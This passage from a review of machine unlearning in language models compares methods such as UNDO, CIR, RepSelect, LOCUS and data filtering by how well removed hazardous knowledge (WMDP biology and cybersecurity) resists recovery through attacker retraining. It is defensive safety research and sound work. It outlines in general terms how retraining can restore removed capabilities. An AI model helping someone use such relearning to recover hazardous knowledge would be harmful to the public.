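Training a student from scratch costs a great deal of computing power. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model and then repaired it, instead of starting from nothing. They call this UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The student's starting weights are:

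*θ*′ = (1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*

Here *θ* stands for the unlearned model's weights, *N* for random noise and *β* for the size of the noise. The most important setting is *α*. When *α* is 0, the student starts as an exact copy of the unlearned model, and when it is 1, none of the old weights remain. The student then learns from the undamaged unlearned model until it has regained at least 95% of its performance on the skills to keep, or has gone through the training data once.

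More damage made the removal last longer, but the repair took more computing power. For Korean, resistance to retraining rose roughly in line with the computing power spent, and even *α* = 0.2 improved it noticeably. For arithmetic, only an *α* of at least 0.55 made a meaningful difference. At UNDO's strongest setting, the resulting model was as resistant as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% as much computing power.

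This is a saving, but it gives up most of the cost advantage of editing a finished model. The method better suits a developer who already plans to distil a model, since applying unlearning to the teacher first adds little to the total cost. The developer also avoids labelling a whole training set.

The results on hazardous knowledge are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, an open model with about 2 billion weights, and tested it on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. UNDO made unlearning with both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to retraining, but MMLU accuracy fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and accuracy. Lee and colleagues suspect that the student had too little training, because they distilled it on only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original pretraining used. They may well be right, but nobody has published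 results from a longer run.

### Selective edits that resisted retraining

Some direct edits have held up under retraining without distillation. Knowledge removed by Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) and RepSelect was far harder to restore by retraining than knowledge removed by the methods they were compared with. LOCUS did less well. Retraining restored part of the removed knowledge, though more slowly than with the methods Das and Roy compared it with.

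Sondej and Yang offer an explanation for the earlier failures. A crude edit breaks general representations, such as the idea of a virus, that also occur in an attacker's retraining text. Retraining repairs these representations, so the model can again recall the hazardous facts that depend on them. If an edit leaves the general representations intact, retraining can't recover the facts this way.

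Sondej and Yang support this with 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same retraining. In each run, they recorded how far WMDP accuracy had fallen when the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, then let the unlearning continue. Retraining undid much of the forgetting that happened after that point, but none that happened before it. Allowing CIR to do ten times as much damage also brought very little extra benefit. They think this explains the results of Deeb and Roger, who allowed the edits to lower retain accuracy by 5%.

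The pattern is striking, but the 0.1% threshold was found by trial and error, as the highest value at which the pattern held. New runs with the threshold fixed in advance would be more convincing. The explanation also concerns short lists of known facts. For a subject as large as virology, an edit might reach the 0.1% threshold long before it had removed enough.

It would be tempting to set these results beside those for filtering and masking and declare a winner. The tests differ too much for that:

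| Study | Weights in the models | Text used for retraining | What the study measured | Comparison with a model that never saw the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | Mostly 8 billion | Other removed facts | Share of accuracy regained | Only for invented birthdays |
| Sondej and Yang | 8 billion | Other removed facts | Accuracy still missing afterwards | None |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | The removed subject | Text needed for full recovery | Yes |
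| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | The removed subject | Text needed for full recovery | Yes |
| Roland and colleagues | 26 million to 5 billion | A fixed amount on the removed subject | Compute ratio afterwards | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | 100 million to 2 billion | A fixed amount on the removed skill | Loss or accuracy during retraining | Yes, except on WMDP |

The thirtyfold advantage is in accuracy still missing and the sevenfold advantage is in tokens, so the two can't be compared directly. More importantly, retraining on other facts can only recover knowledge still hidden in the model, while retraining on the subject itself can also teach it again. CIR might do very well against the first kind of attack and no better than RMU against the second.

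The missing comparison is hard to make for the edited models, which are versions of Llama and other large open models. It would require pretraining the same model again on a filtered version of its original data, which outsiders don't have. The filtering and masking studies could train models for this comparison because their models were small.

### Whether a more precise removal is easier to undo

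Removing a skill more precisely may make it easier to relearn. A commenter on Roger's post imagined removing everything about Harry Potter from a model and nothing else. This would leave "a giant HP-shaped hole", which a little retraining might fill. Similarly, a model that has lost hazardous virology but kept immunology, genetics and ordinary virology already has most of what it needs to relearn the hazardous part.

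The commenter argued that a relearning test might then be too harsh, because it would fail a model that really had lost the information. Roger was not reassured. If a small amount of retraining can restore the information, an attacker can restore it too, whether or not the model had really lost it.

Sondej and Yang found that the least damaging edits were the most durable, which supports the opposite conclusion. Both conclusions could be right, because a precise edit may leave less of the skill for retraining to uncover, while the intact neighbours make the skill quicker to learn afresh. Comparing the edited model with a filtered model can separate these two effects only if both have kept the same neighbours.

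The Wikipedia experiment gives a rough idea of the size of the second effect. The weakly filtered model was trained on the articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science, and the strictly filtered model was not. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million tokens of biology text for recovery, only about 8% less than the 92 million the strictly filtered model needed. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep medicine. But the two models were also trained on different amounts of general text, and encyclopedia articles on earth science are much further from biology than vaccine research is from hazardous virology.

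Rathi and Radford's filters show that removal can be more precise without being less durable. Token replacement was more precise than document filtering and spared biology better, and undoing it took almost nine times as much text. But token replacement had also removed far more of the model's medical skill, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of precision.

There is hardly any evidence on whether a skill comes back after the most precise edits. Bushnaq never tested how quickly German would return after the single-number edit. Wybitul and colleagues measured how much damage unlearning did in their six models, but not whether the forgetting lasted longer in the less entangled ones. No published comparison holds the amount of forgetting constant, varies only how much of the neighbouring knowledge survives, and measures relearning.
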